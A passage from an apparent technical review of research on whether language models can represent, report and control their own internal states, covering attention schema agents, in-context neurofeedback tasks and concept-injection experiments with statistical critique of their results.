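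When Llama was asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer, changing the surprise directions did not change its reply. Its explicit reports of authorship in that test relied on a separate comparison between the answer and information stored at the user's question.

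## Networks that model their own attention

Some researchers build a representation of a network's own processing into the network and measure whether it performs better, rather than searching a trained network for such a representation. Most of this work concerns attention, because a theory from neuroscience predicts that a system can control its attention better if it has a model of that attention.

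### The attention schema theory

Signals in the brain compete for limited processing, and attention is the process by which some of them win. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain controls this competition using a simplified model of it, the attention schema. They compare it to the body schema, the brain's rough model of the body. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, explain that the body schema describes the current position of the limbs and predicts how they will respond to a command, but leaves out muscles and tendons. An attention schema would similarly describe where attention is now and predict where it is likely to move and what effect it will have, without any detail about neurons.

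The theory also holds that people believe they have subjective awareness because this simplified model misdescribes attention as something non-physical. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) objects that even if a model of attention helps with control, this does not explain why its contents should produce judgements of awareness. The experiments on networks mostly test whether a schema is useful, which can be assessed separately.

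### Having attention and representing it

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources, and adds that its relation to the mechanisms used in machine learning is not always clear. In a transformer, attention is a specific calculation. For a query q, and keys k_s and values v_s at the available positions s, a head's weights a_s and output o are

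a_s = exp(q · k_s / √d) / Σ_r exp(q · k_r / √d)

o = Σ_s a_s v_s

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights a_s determine what information moves, but only the output o leaves the head. If two positions hold the same value vector and share all the weight, the head outputs that vector whether the split is 90 to 10 or 10 to 90, so later layers cannot recover the split.

Value vectors usually differ between positions, so a head's output often contains clues to its attention weights. An output with a lot of information about Paris suggests that the head attended to a passage about Paris. But this is still information about the passage. To represent its attention, the network would need a state that tracks where attention is directed, regardless of the content there, and that influences later processing, for instance by helping to redirect attention.

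A transformer also has no obvious counterpart to the higher brain regions that direct top-down attention. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) suggests that self-attention is closer to bottom-up attention, which is drawn by striking stimuli. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, accept that artificial and biological attention have different mechanisms, but argue that both select some features to have more influence on later processing, so a model of that selection should help to predict behaviour in either case.

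### An agent with a movable spotlight

Wilterson and Graziano trained a small network to play catch. A ball falls through a 10-by-10 grid of pixels, changing direction at an unpredictable moment, and the network moves a paddle to meet it. At each step, every pixel outside a 3-by-3 "spotlight" has a 50% chance of being black, which nearly hides the ball. The spotlight contains no noise, so the network has to keep it on the ball. The network's input also includes a second grid, the attention schema, which shows the location of the spotlight but not the ball.

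After 150,000 training games, the network scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking the ball and 0.8 out of 2 for catching it. Both scores fell sharply when the researchers blanked the second grid during test games. This drop alone is weak evidence, since networks often do badly without an input they have learned to rely on. The researchers therefore also trained networks with the grid blank from the start, and these scored only about 0.4 for tracking.

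The networks without the grid still had the essential information, because the noise-free patch in the picture showed where the spotlight was. Wilterson and Graziano conclude that an explicit description of attention makes it much easier to control, though they accept that a larger network or more training might have produced the same performance without one. The researchers supplied this description, so the network had to learn only how to use it, not how to produce it.

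In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024), Piefke, Doerig and colleagues tested whether a network would develop a schema by itself. They replaced the automatic display in the second grid with a black square that started at the spotlight's location and that the network could then move independently. They also removed the original network's memory of earlier frames. The new network scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking, about the same as a network with a built-in schema (3.73). When the researchers randomised the square's movements, the score fell to 0.93, so the network was using the square.

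To find out what information the square carried, they trained a separate network to infer the spotlight's location from it. This network was right 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance, but it was still right 40% of the time when the square moved randomly, partly because the square and the spotlight both moved down one row at every step. The spotlight's location could be inferred with 60% accuracy from the picture alone and 81% from the picture and the square together. The square therefore carried some information about the spotlight's location that the picture lacked, although it did not copy the spotlight's movements.

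The square was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. With no noise, the ball is visible everywhere, and when every pixel outside the spotlight is black, the spotlight is easy to locate. Piefke and colleagues conclude that a schema emerges when attention is important and it is hard to infer from the input where attention is.

It is less certain that the square represented attention. The spotlight was almost always on the ball, so a square that marked the ball's likely position would also predict the spotlight's position. A better test would be to push the spotlight off the ball and check which of the two the square followed. The researchers also made a schema easy to learn by providing a square of the right size that could move only in the same three directions as the spotlight.

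### Modelling the attention of others

The theory also predicts that a system with a model of its own attention will be better at predicting other agents. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues tested this in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023) with teams of agents that had to avoid ghosts or clean a maze. The researchers compared five designs. One had only an attention layer, and the others added a recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) before the attention layer, after it, alongside it, or as a schema. In the schema design, the recurrent network learned to predict the output of attention and could switch off individual attention weights.

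The schema design did best, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. They also trained the schema to predict the attention layer's output, which is the information attention retrieved, rather than the weights that determined which inputs it came from. They did not test whether the schema could represent another agent's attention, and left that to later work.

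Farrell and colleagues tested this more directly, with networks that classified pictures of objects such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some had a schema module that predicted the network's attention and switched off some of the weights. The researchers recorded the attention of one network, the sender, and made a scrambled copy of each recording. They trained the last layers of another network, the receiver, to distinguish real recordings from scrambled ones. The table shows the receivers' average accuracy; chance is 50%.

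| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema did not improve picture classification or the learning of a second classification task, so the benefit did not come simply from making the network more complex. The sender's schema mattered more than the receiver's. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network becomes more regular when it is trained to predict itself, and cite work by Premakumar and colleagues in which networks trained to predict their own activations made those activations simpler.

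The sender's effect may have a simpler explanation. The researchers recorded the schema networks' attention after the module had set some weights to zero, whereas the control networks had no such module. Scrambling may be easier to spot in a pattern with gaps, whether or not the sender can predict its own attention. To separate these explanations, researchers could test senders that set some weights to zero but are not trained to predict their own attention.

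In a second task, pairs of networks coloured a picture together and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76. In mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels while its partner kept colouring cautiously. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema mainly made a network easier for its partner to predict. Being predictable helps cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that the network itself uses a model of attention to understand others.

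### Adding a schema to standard transformers

In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) inserted a schema into the attention calculation of otherwise standard transformers. Their module compresses the query-key scores into entries from a learned codebook, reconstructs the scores from these entries, and adds the reconstructed scores to the original ones. The selected entries therefore describe the current pattern of attention and also change it.

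The module raised accuracy from 78.66% to 96.71% in image models trained from scratch on two tasks about clusters of dots, such as judging whether they form an equilateral triangle. Other gains were much smaller. Adding the module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, raised accuracy on one test of textual inference from 58.7% to 62.4%, but barely improved the score on a sentence-similarity test (0.8644 to 0.8651, p = 0.58). Under one kind of adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image to cause errors, the module made performance worse on one dataset and better on another.

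The standard models lacked the module's extra parameters and compression step, either of which might explain the gains without any benefit from self-modelling. Saxena and colleagues found that the model used different codes for photographs of objects and for house numbers, which suggests that the codes distinguish kinds of processing. They did not test whether the model could report what the codes represented.

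### Can language models report where they attend?

There seems to be no published experiment in which a language model reports where it is attending and researchers check the answer against measured or altered attention. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, claim that frontier models already monitor and adjust their attention. They cite as support a paper by Pepper and colleagues whose title refers to training lightweight adapters on vector-label pairs. An ability that comes from trained adapters would not show that models monitor their attention without such training.

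In the closest test, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered components of eight open models and asked the models whether their computation had changed. No model did reliably better than chance. Ferrara's method could alter attention heads, but most trials changed the residual stream. Asking a model whether something has changed is also different from asking where it is attending.

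Other studies examine which parts of a prompt affect the answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes each of three parts of a prompt in turn and counts how often the model's answer changes. The model has to identify the part whose removal changes the answer most often. In one example, removing an instruction to convert the units changed all five sampled answers, while removing an instruction to give too small a number changed none, because the model had ignored it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains a model to predict the effects of such removals.

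These tasks concern influence, which differs from attention. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that average attention weights are an unreliable guide to which words influence a model's output, but that weighting the heads based on removal experiments works well. A model might also predict the effect of a removal by reasoning about the prompt, as a person could.

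A model could report its attention correctly by guessing from the text. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention each word receives across 67 models and 850 documents, to determine how much of the pattern depends on the text and how much on the model. To the extent that models share a pattern, one model could describe another's attention without access to it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) finds that attention heads help produce reports of injected concepts, and *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) finds that attention shifts towards an altered sentence, but neither result shows that the model represents where its heads are attending.

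### An experiment that would test it

In a better test, the model could not infer from the text alone where it had attended. Researchers could put the same sentence in two places in a long document and ask a question that the sentence answers. They would first use ablation to find the heads that retrieve the answer. While the model answers, they would multiply those heads' attention weights on one randomly chosen copy by a constant, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1. They would then remove the intervention and ask the model which copy it had used.

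The document and the answer would be the same whichever copy the researchers chose, so an outside reader could only guess which one it was. The retrieved content would also be nearly the same, so the model couldn't name a passage just because its subject was active. Researchers should keep the change in attention within its normal range and discard trials in which the change alters the answer.

Success would show that the model had kept some information about which copy it read, but that information could be a trace of position in the retrieved vector. Normandale and colleagues propose going further by finding a candidate variable for self-modelling, changing it, and checking whether both the model's priorities and its reports shift. For attention, researchers would look for a direction that tracks the attended location across many documents, then transfer its value between runs. If the direction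 works as an attention schema, the transfer should change both the reported location and where the heads attend next, while leaving the retrieved facts intact.

A model that failed to report its attention might still contain information about it. In Ferrara's study, a Qwen model fine-tuned to report changes to its activations correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered test runs, although the original model could not. Fine-tuning on attention labels could likewise show that a model can report its attention, but the training would also create the ability that researchers hoped to find.

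The same limit applies to the agents with attention schemas. They show that a model of attention can be useful, but their designers either supplied the schema, trained the network to predict its attention, or provided a convenient place to store the information. The designers also usually set a task that called for controlling attention, such as keeping a single spotlight on a ball. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and next-word prediction does not directly reward it for representing where any of them attends. Such a representation might still help with prediction, but these agents provide no evidence that ordinary training produces one.

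## Asking models to predict and control labels made from their own activations

Researchers can also teach a model what to report without changing its weights, by putting labelled examples in the prompt. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it. For example, someone might try to lower a fear score computed from their brain activity while looking at a picture of a spider.

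### From activations to labels

Ji-An and colleagues took 1,200 sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They used half to choose directions in activation space and the other half for the experiments. One direction came from a probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of behaviour. The others were principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them.

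For each sentence, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the sentence's tokens at one layer. They projected this average, h, onto the chosen direction w and converted the resulting score a into a label y:

a = w · h

y = 1 if a > θ, otherwise y = 0

The threshold θ was the median score, so each label applied to about half the sentences. The prompt showed the model up to 256 labelled sentences, described each label as a score of the activation of its "brain", and asked for the label of a new sentence. The prompt did not identify the direction.

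Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate with more examples. It did best on the morality direction, and better on the first principal components than on later ones. It remained far less accurate than a linear classifier with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their activations.

The control task used the same kind of prompt but told the model to imitate one of the labels. In the explicit version, the model wrote a new sentence. In the implicit version, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could change only how it processed it. They measured control as the gap between the average scores under the two instructions, divided by the pooled standard deviation s:

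d = (average a when imitating 1 − average a when imitating 0) / s

Models shifted their scores in the instructed direction in both versions, though much less in the implicit one. The effect was generally larger in bigger models and later layers. Llama 3.1 70B sometimes pushed its activations beyond their usual range when it could write its own sentences.

Instructions aimed at one direction also moved others. On average, the target moved more than the other directions when it was one of the tested components up to the 32nd, but less when it was the 128th or 512th. Ji-An and colleagues infer that models can control a space of 32 to 128 dimensions. This estimate is rough because they tested no components between the 32nd and 128th and counted a direction as controllable even if it moved only slightly more than average.

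### What the sentences give away

A model could predict the morality labels from the sentences alone, because most sentences with one label describe decent behaviour. Singh and colleagues removed this cue by shuffling the dataset's labels before training the probe. The resulting probe still defined a direction in activation space, so a model with full access to its activations could in principle predict the probe's labels perfectly. But for two Llama models and a Qwen model, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

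The principal components need a different control, because nobody chose them for their meaning. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the average of each sentence's input embeddings, the vectors that the network looks up for tokens before any layer processes them. Given as many training examples as the model had in its prompt, the classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. Simple properties of the words were therefore enough to recover the labels, even though the labels came from activations.

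Correct answers in this task are not evidence for or against privileged access. A system without it could do equally well, and a model with it might use its activations even when the words would have been enough. The failure on shuffled labels is more direct evidence of a limit, but it concerns arbitrary directions learned from a list of examples. A model might have access to a state that matters in its normal processing and still be unable to work out which obscure direction the examples represent. Singh and colleagues accordingly say that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it.

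The explicit control task has the same problem. A model that notices that the label marks decent behaviour can write a sentence about decent behaviour, and its activations will change because the words are different.

### Which of two beliefs dominates

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) chose a target that is harder to guess from the text. They gave models questions such as "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" The models had learned in training that the answer is Paris, so two beliefs competed while they reasoned.

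To measure the competition, they copied activations from the model's reasoning into an unrelated prompt that made the model describe whatever the activation encoded. A belief's dominance at position i is the average over the L layers,

φ(i, b) = (1/L) Σ_ℓ ψ(h_i^ℓ, b)

where ψ indicates how consistently the descriptions of activation h_i^ℓ mention belief b. The difference in dominance between the two beliefs, measured over the whole answer, predicted the final answer in 90% of cases, compared with 73.6% for the logit lens. Strengthening the losing belief also shifted the model's preference towards it in most trials.

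Singh and colleagues then divided the dominance scores into low, middle and high, showed the model 30 labelled questions, and had it predict the labels of new ones. They compared its accuracy with that of classifiers given only the input embeddings of the question's subject and the false answer, such as "George Auriol" and "London".

| Belief whose dominance was predicted | Model, from 30 examples | Classifier, from two input embeddings |
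|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer, Gemma 3 27B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Answer in the prompt, Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Remembered answer, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The classifiers saw only the names, so they had no sign that the question contained a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on something like how common the names are. The comparison is less even than the one for principal components, because the classifiers learned from a balanced selection from half of the 900 questions, while the models had 30 examples. It shows that the names alone reveal a good deal about the labels, but not that the models relied on them.

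Chance accuracy was 0.33, but always choosing the most common label would beat that, because the three labels were not equally common in the test questions. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight. The models scored 0.40 to 0.46, compared with 0.17 to 0.24 for always choosing the most common label, so they had clearly learned something. However, a score of 0.24 implies that the most common label covered about 56% of the questions in at least one of the four label sets, so always choosing it there would have been more accurate than the model.

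A December 2026 revision of the paper adds a test that comes closer to testing for privileged access, in which each model also predicts labels made from the other's activations. On 356 questions where Gemma clearly favoured one belief and Llama did not, both models predicted their own labels better than the other's. This is the best evidence from this method that models use something specific to themselves. However, choosing the questions this way may favour a model whose guesses happen to be as extreme or as moderate as its own labels. The advantage could also come from first-order information, such as how strongly each model associates Auriol with Paris.

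Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected an activation that encoded the false answer while the model read the question. Gemma then predicted high dominance for that answer on 47% of questions, up from 17%. Across both models, the injection moved the average label by 0.52 in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 for an unrelated belief, so the model was not just reacting to a disturbance. But if the model estimates the label from the names, changing its internal representation of a name would have the same effect. The researchers accept that ordinary processing of the injected content could explain the shift.

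They also tested whether models use the conflict between beliefs to decide what to do. When Llama had given the remembered answer, they strengthened both beliefs at once. This changed the answer in 10.3% of cases when Llama was told to trust the user over its own knowledge, and in 1.4% when it was told the opposite. They interpret the gap as a sign that Llama tracks the conflict. A simpler possibility is that the first instruction had already brought Llama closer to giving the user's answer, so strengthening both beliefs changed its answer more often.

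### A fixed sentence and a hidden rule

In Ji-An and colleagues' implicit control task, the researchers supply the words, which seems to avoid the problem of the model choosing its own. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the model may still plan a decent sentence after seeing the examples. Its activations could then reflect that plan even while it processes the researchers' words.

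Their own version has no labelled examples. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while maximising a score, without telling it the scoring rule. After each turn, a probe for sentiment, morality or truth computed a probability p from the activations, and the model saw 100p, rounded down, as its score. The model saw 100 minus this score in a second condition and random scores in a third. Someone reading the conversation could not tell what the score measured. A model that can control the measured state should raise p in the first condition and lower it in the second.

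With the sentiment probe at the middle layer, p rose in all three conditions. Aoki and colleagues ran 120 tests across datasets, models and layers, half on the probe's output and half on how the model classified the sentence. In 45 of them, the first two conditions differed significantly in the expected direction after correction for multiple testing. Of these 45 tests, 24 involved sentiment. All the effects were small (below 0.5 standard deviations for the probe's output).

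That many significant results are unlikely to be due to chance, but the sentiment results may not show control. A high score reads like praise. If the probe already scores a sentence as positive, the first condition amounts to praising the model and the second to criticising it, and either could change the tone of the conversation enough to change the probe's score.

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) used 42 measures of the activations, most without an obvious meaning, which makes praise a less likely explanation. In their first experiment, one model wrote sentences to raise or lower a score computed from its own activations or another model's. They scaled the scores so that 98% of a reference set of sentences fell within a 100-point range. After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores by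 24 points, and Qwen 3.5 27B had moved its own by 11. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts. Each could learn from the feedback which sentences worked, without access to the activations behind the score.

Their second experiment fixed the sentence for 30 turns and told the model to maximise the score in some sessions and minimise it in others. To remove the effect of the instruction itself, they compared real feedback with random feedback:

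control = (real − random, when maximising) − (real − random, when minimising)

Seven of the ten models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The other three were Qwen 3.5 27B (1.8 points), Qwen 3.6 27B (1.1) and Gemma 4 31B (0.4). Telling the two Qwen models how the score was computed made no difference. Smaller models from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families showed no control, so the ability may depend on size.

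These small effects are harder to explain away than the earlier ones because the words never changed and the rule could be kept hidden. But Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently when it is maximising than when it is minimising. If the control is real, the model's later processing must depend on how its earlier processing was scored. This dependence could be just a tendency to repeat whatever preceded a good score, and Baldelli and colleagues do not call it introspection.

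### Thinking about aquariums

Control is easier to find when the prompt names the target. Lindsey told Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured how closely the activations on the sentence's tokens matched a vector for that word. In certain layers, the match was closer when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, but it was above baseline in both cases. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction. The basic pattern appeared in every model Lindsey tested, including the less capable ones.

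The higher match after "don't think about" looks like the ordinary effect of mentioning a word, since later tokens can retrieve it through attention. Mention alone does not explain why the two instructions have different effects, but a network that predicts text has to distinguish topics the prompt asks for from topics it rules out, which requires no access to its own activations. In a broader study by Kowalski and colleagues, which Baldelli and colleagues summarise, almost every model made a concept easier to detect when asked to think about it. When models were asked not to, the concept was as detectable as when the prompt never mentioned it. This suggests that an instruction can cancel the effect of mention, but it is not evidence that a model can push a concept below its normal level.

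Models can also compute and represent information that the prompt does not contain. Baldelli and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and colleagues in which a model, asked to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, represented the correct number internally. This is control in a useful sense, because the instruction changes what the network computes without changing what it writes. But the model only has to represent the number of characters, not the fact that it is counting them.

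Another control could help separate self-control from ordinary reading. Researchers could tell the model that someone else was thinking about aquariums while writing the same sentence, then have the model copy it. If the match with the aquarium vector rose just as much as in the original experiment, the original result would need no explanation specific to the model's own states. If it rose much more when the model itself was told to think about aquariums, the network would at least be distinguishing a request to think about something from a description of someone else doing so.

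## Concept injection: changing an internal state and asking whether the model noticed

In the main experiment, Lindsey added a concept directly to Claude models' activations and asked whether they detected anything. The concept did not appear in the text, unlike in the same paper's experiment where the prompt told the models to think about aquariums. The prompt was the same on every trial, so someone who saw only the question could only guess whether a concept had been injected.

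### Making and adding a concept vector

To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread." and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply. Lindsey then repeated this with 100 other words, from "desks" to "enigmas", and subtracted their average:

v = h("Tell me about bread.") − average of h("Tell me about w.") over 100 other words w

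The subtraction removes what all the requests have in common, such as the fact that a user wants an explanation. The remainder should mostly represent the concept, though Lindsey cautions that it may also carry other meanings for the model. Lindsey made 50 vectors this way from a random list of words, including "dust", "trumpets", "secrecy" and "dirigibles".

In an injection trial, the activation h at the chosen layer becomes

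h′ = h + αv

at every token from just before the question to the end of the model's answer. Lindsey tried strengths (α) of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout the network, and always added a vector at the layer it came from.

Strengths in different studies are hard to compare, because the effect of α depends on how long v is relative to h. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids this problem by giving v a length of 1 and scaling it to the activation:

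h′ = h + α‖h‖v

With this formula, a strength of 0.5 always adds a vector half as long as the activation itself.

### The question and the grading

In Lindsey's prompt, an interpretability researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok." from the model, the researcher asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about.

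Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and correctly identified the concept. It also had to report the injected thought before or while mentioning the concept.

This last condition enforces Lindsey's internality criterion, because a steered model may write the concept's name and then infer the injection from its own output. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, then referred to its "typical amphitheaters", called this odd and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

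If the reply instead begins by reporting an injection, the text so far contains no clue that one occurred. Without an injection, the model usually answers that it detects nothing, so the change must come from something in its activations. Reporting the injection before naming the concept is much weaker evidence that the model can identify the concept, since a steered model tends to mention it anyway.

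### Too weak, too strong

At low injection strengths, the model usually denies noticing an injected thought, as it normally does, though the concept sometimes still influences its wording. In one case, with "oceans" injected, the model denied any injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

At high injection strengths, the concept dominates the model's output, an effect Lindsey calls "brain damage". A model injected with "dust" described a speck of dust as if it could see one, and a model injected with "vegetables" replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Stronger injections often produce garbled text.

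Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, but some concepts went undetected at strengths that were sufficient for others. In a successful trial with "constellations", Claude Opus 4.1 reported a sudden awareness of constellations, specifically Orion and the Big Dipper, that felt distinct from the natural flow of the conversation. Lindsey regards only the detection and identification of the concept as verified. The description of how it felt may be embellishment, which the prompt makes more likely by mentioning thoughts and minds.

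### How often Claude succeeded

At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Opus 4 did similarly well, and the other public Claude models did worse, in no clear order of capability. None of the public models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Lindsey also tested base models, but they made so many false reports that none scored above zero after these were subtracted. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to eliciting the ability. But base models don't reliably answer as an assistant, so this test may suit them badly.

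The 20% figure is imprecise because Lindsey ran only 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. It represents about ten successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. It is also the best result from a search over many combinations, which tends to make it too high. On the other hand, the task was unlike anything in the model's training, and Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode".

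An injection might simply make the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of "yes" did not rise. When the prompt let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the model detected the injection in nine of 50 trials (18%), compared with about ten with the original prompt. Fifty trials are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the prompts.

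Other vectors had effects that were weaker or harder to interpret. The model reported nothing until random vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then reported something in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors (−v) were about as effective as ordinary ones at strength 4. In both cases, the model named words with no clear pattern, including "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Nobody knows what these vectors represent in the model, but Lindsey suspects that it made up these answers, even if it had detected a disturbance.

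Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", though it had some success in every category, including verbs, countries and famous people. A detector that responded only to the size of a disturbance would not detect abstract nouns better unless their vectors were longer.

The model also did better when the prompt explained the experiment. When Lindsey instead asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. One of them described "architectural spaces" after an injection of "amphitheaters".

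### What zero false positives allows

That question about unusual experiences also got a "yes" on 20% of trials without any injection. If Lindsey had used it for the main experiment and counted only affirmative answers, a hit rate of 20% would not have been evidence of detection. A hit rate is informative only when compared with the false positive rate, because a model that always answered "yes" would have a hit rate of 100% without detecting anything.

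A count of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If a model makes false reports at a rate p, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce no false positives at least 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This gives a 95% upper bound on the false positive rate. The table shows this bound for Lindsey's experiment and for a later one on two large open models.

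| Model | Trials without an injection | False positives | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |

Lindsey's main result remains clearly significant after this correction. If injections made no difference, the chance that ten positive reports among 150 trials would all fall in the 50 with an injection is about 1 in 100,000. Searching over a hundred combinations of layer and strength would raise this to about 1 in 1,000. The scoring also made an effect harder to show, because a hit required the right concept, while any claim of an injection counted as a false positive.

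The lowest detection rates are not good evidence that the models detected the injections. At its least sensitive layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% of trials, but 30 control trials with no false reports are consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 9.5%. Llama's lowest detection rate, 4.3%, is also below the 5.8% upper bound on its false-positive rate.

The bound matters even more if someone uses such reports as warnings. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand contains an injection, that the model detects 20% of them, and that its false positive rate is 3%. In a million conversations, it would give 200 correct warnings and about 30,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. An experimenter would need thousands of trials without an injection, preferably with varied prompts, to show that the false positive rate is low enough for this use. The bounds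 in the table apply only to the prompt the researchers used.

### Models that detect an injection and guess "apple"

Lindsey's main measure combines detection with identification, so it cannot show whether one depends on the other. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately in a much larger experiment on the two open models in the table. They used Lindsey's prompt and injected 821 concepts (the original 50 plus 771 more nouns) at many layers and strengths, for a total of 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama.

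Detection was highest for injections at layer 30, where Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%, averaged over injection strengths. Correct identification peaked at only 13.9% for Qwen, at layer 70, and 12.9% for Llama, at layer 30.

The detection rates are not comparable with Lindsey's 20%, which required correct identification. Lederman and Mahowald also left out incoherent replies, which Lindsey counted as failures, and told their grader to be very lenient about related words, so "cold", for example, would count as a correct identification of "snow". By Lindsey's standard, both open models would probably do worse than Opus 4.1.

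When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 wrong guesses). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high for both models. In Lindsey's earlier experiments, a variant of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals most often named "apple" and "elephant" when it reported an injection that had not happened.

Part of the explanation may be that "apple" is a default word. An unaltered Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". But Llama gives it 0.01%, and the injection prompt alone did not make "apple" likely in Qwen, so the default can't be the full explanation. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts.

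Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. They argue that if detection revealed the content, wrong guesses should at least be related to the injected concept. But the grading partly guarantees that they are not, because the grader counted anything in the same semantic neighbourhood as correct and only clearly unrelated words as wrong. The concentration of wrong guesses on a single word is better evidence, because lenient grading would not produce it.

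### Separating detection from identification

Three further experiments tried to change detection and identification independently. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This unprompted word caused no false positives, which would have been expected if the models detected injections from oddities in the conversation. When they also injected the concept, the word improved identification more than detection at every layer. At the layers with the largest gains, Qwen's correct identifications rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its detections rose from 22.7% to 34.1%.

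This fits an account in which the model detects a disturbance and then gets a plausible name for it from elsewhere. But it does not show that the disturbance carries no content, because a person who dimly sees a face in a crowd is also more likely to name it after hearing the right name.

In the second experiment, the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, so Qwen wrote its answer without steering. Detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been at layer 50 or above. Many correct identifications at those layers therefore seem to come from continued steering, which pushes the model towards the word as it writes.

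At layers 20 to 40, though, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Some information about the concept must have persisted after the injection ended, presumably in the key-value cache. This experiment therefore separates detection from identification least clearly at layers that include 20 to 35, where the control experiments give the most support to Qwen's claims of detection.

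The third experiment examined when the model named a concept after injections at those earlier layers. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35. A grader reading partial replies could often tell from the first token whether the model would report an injection. Wrong names came next, and correct names came last. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model starts with a default guess, which continued steering sometimes overcomes.

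The experiments are good evidence that detection can occur without identification, and that steering helps to produce many of the correct names. They are weaker evidence that detection doesn't depend on content at all. Lindsey had more success with abstract nouns, which suggests that a vector's content affects the chance of success, and the signal could contain information about the concept that the model fails to put into words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also supports the distinction between detection and identification, finding that identification relies on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

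### Hands, a cow and another model

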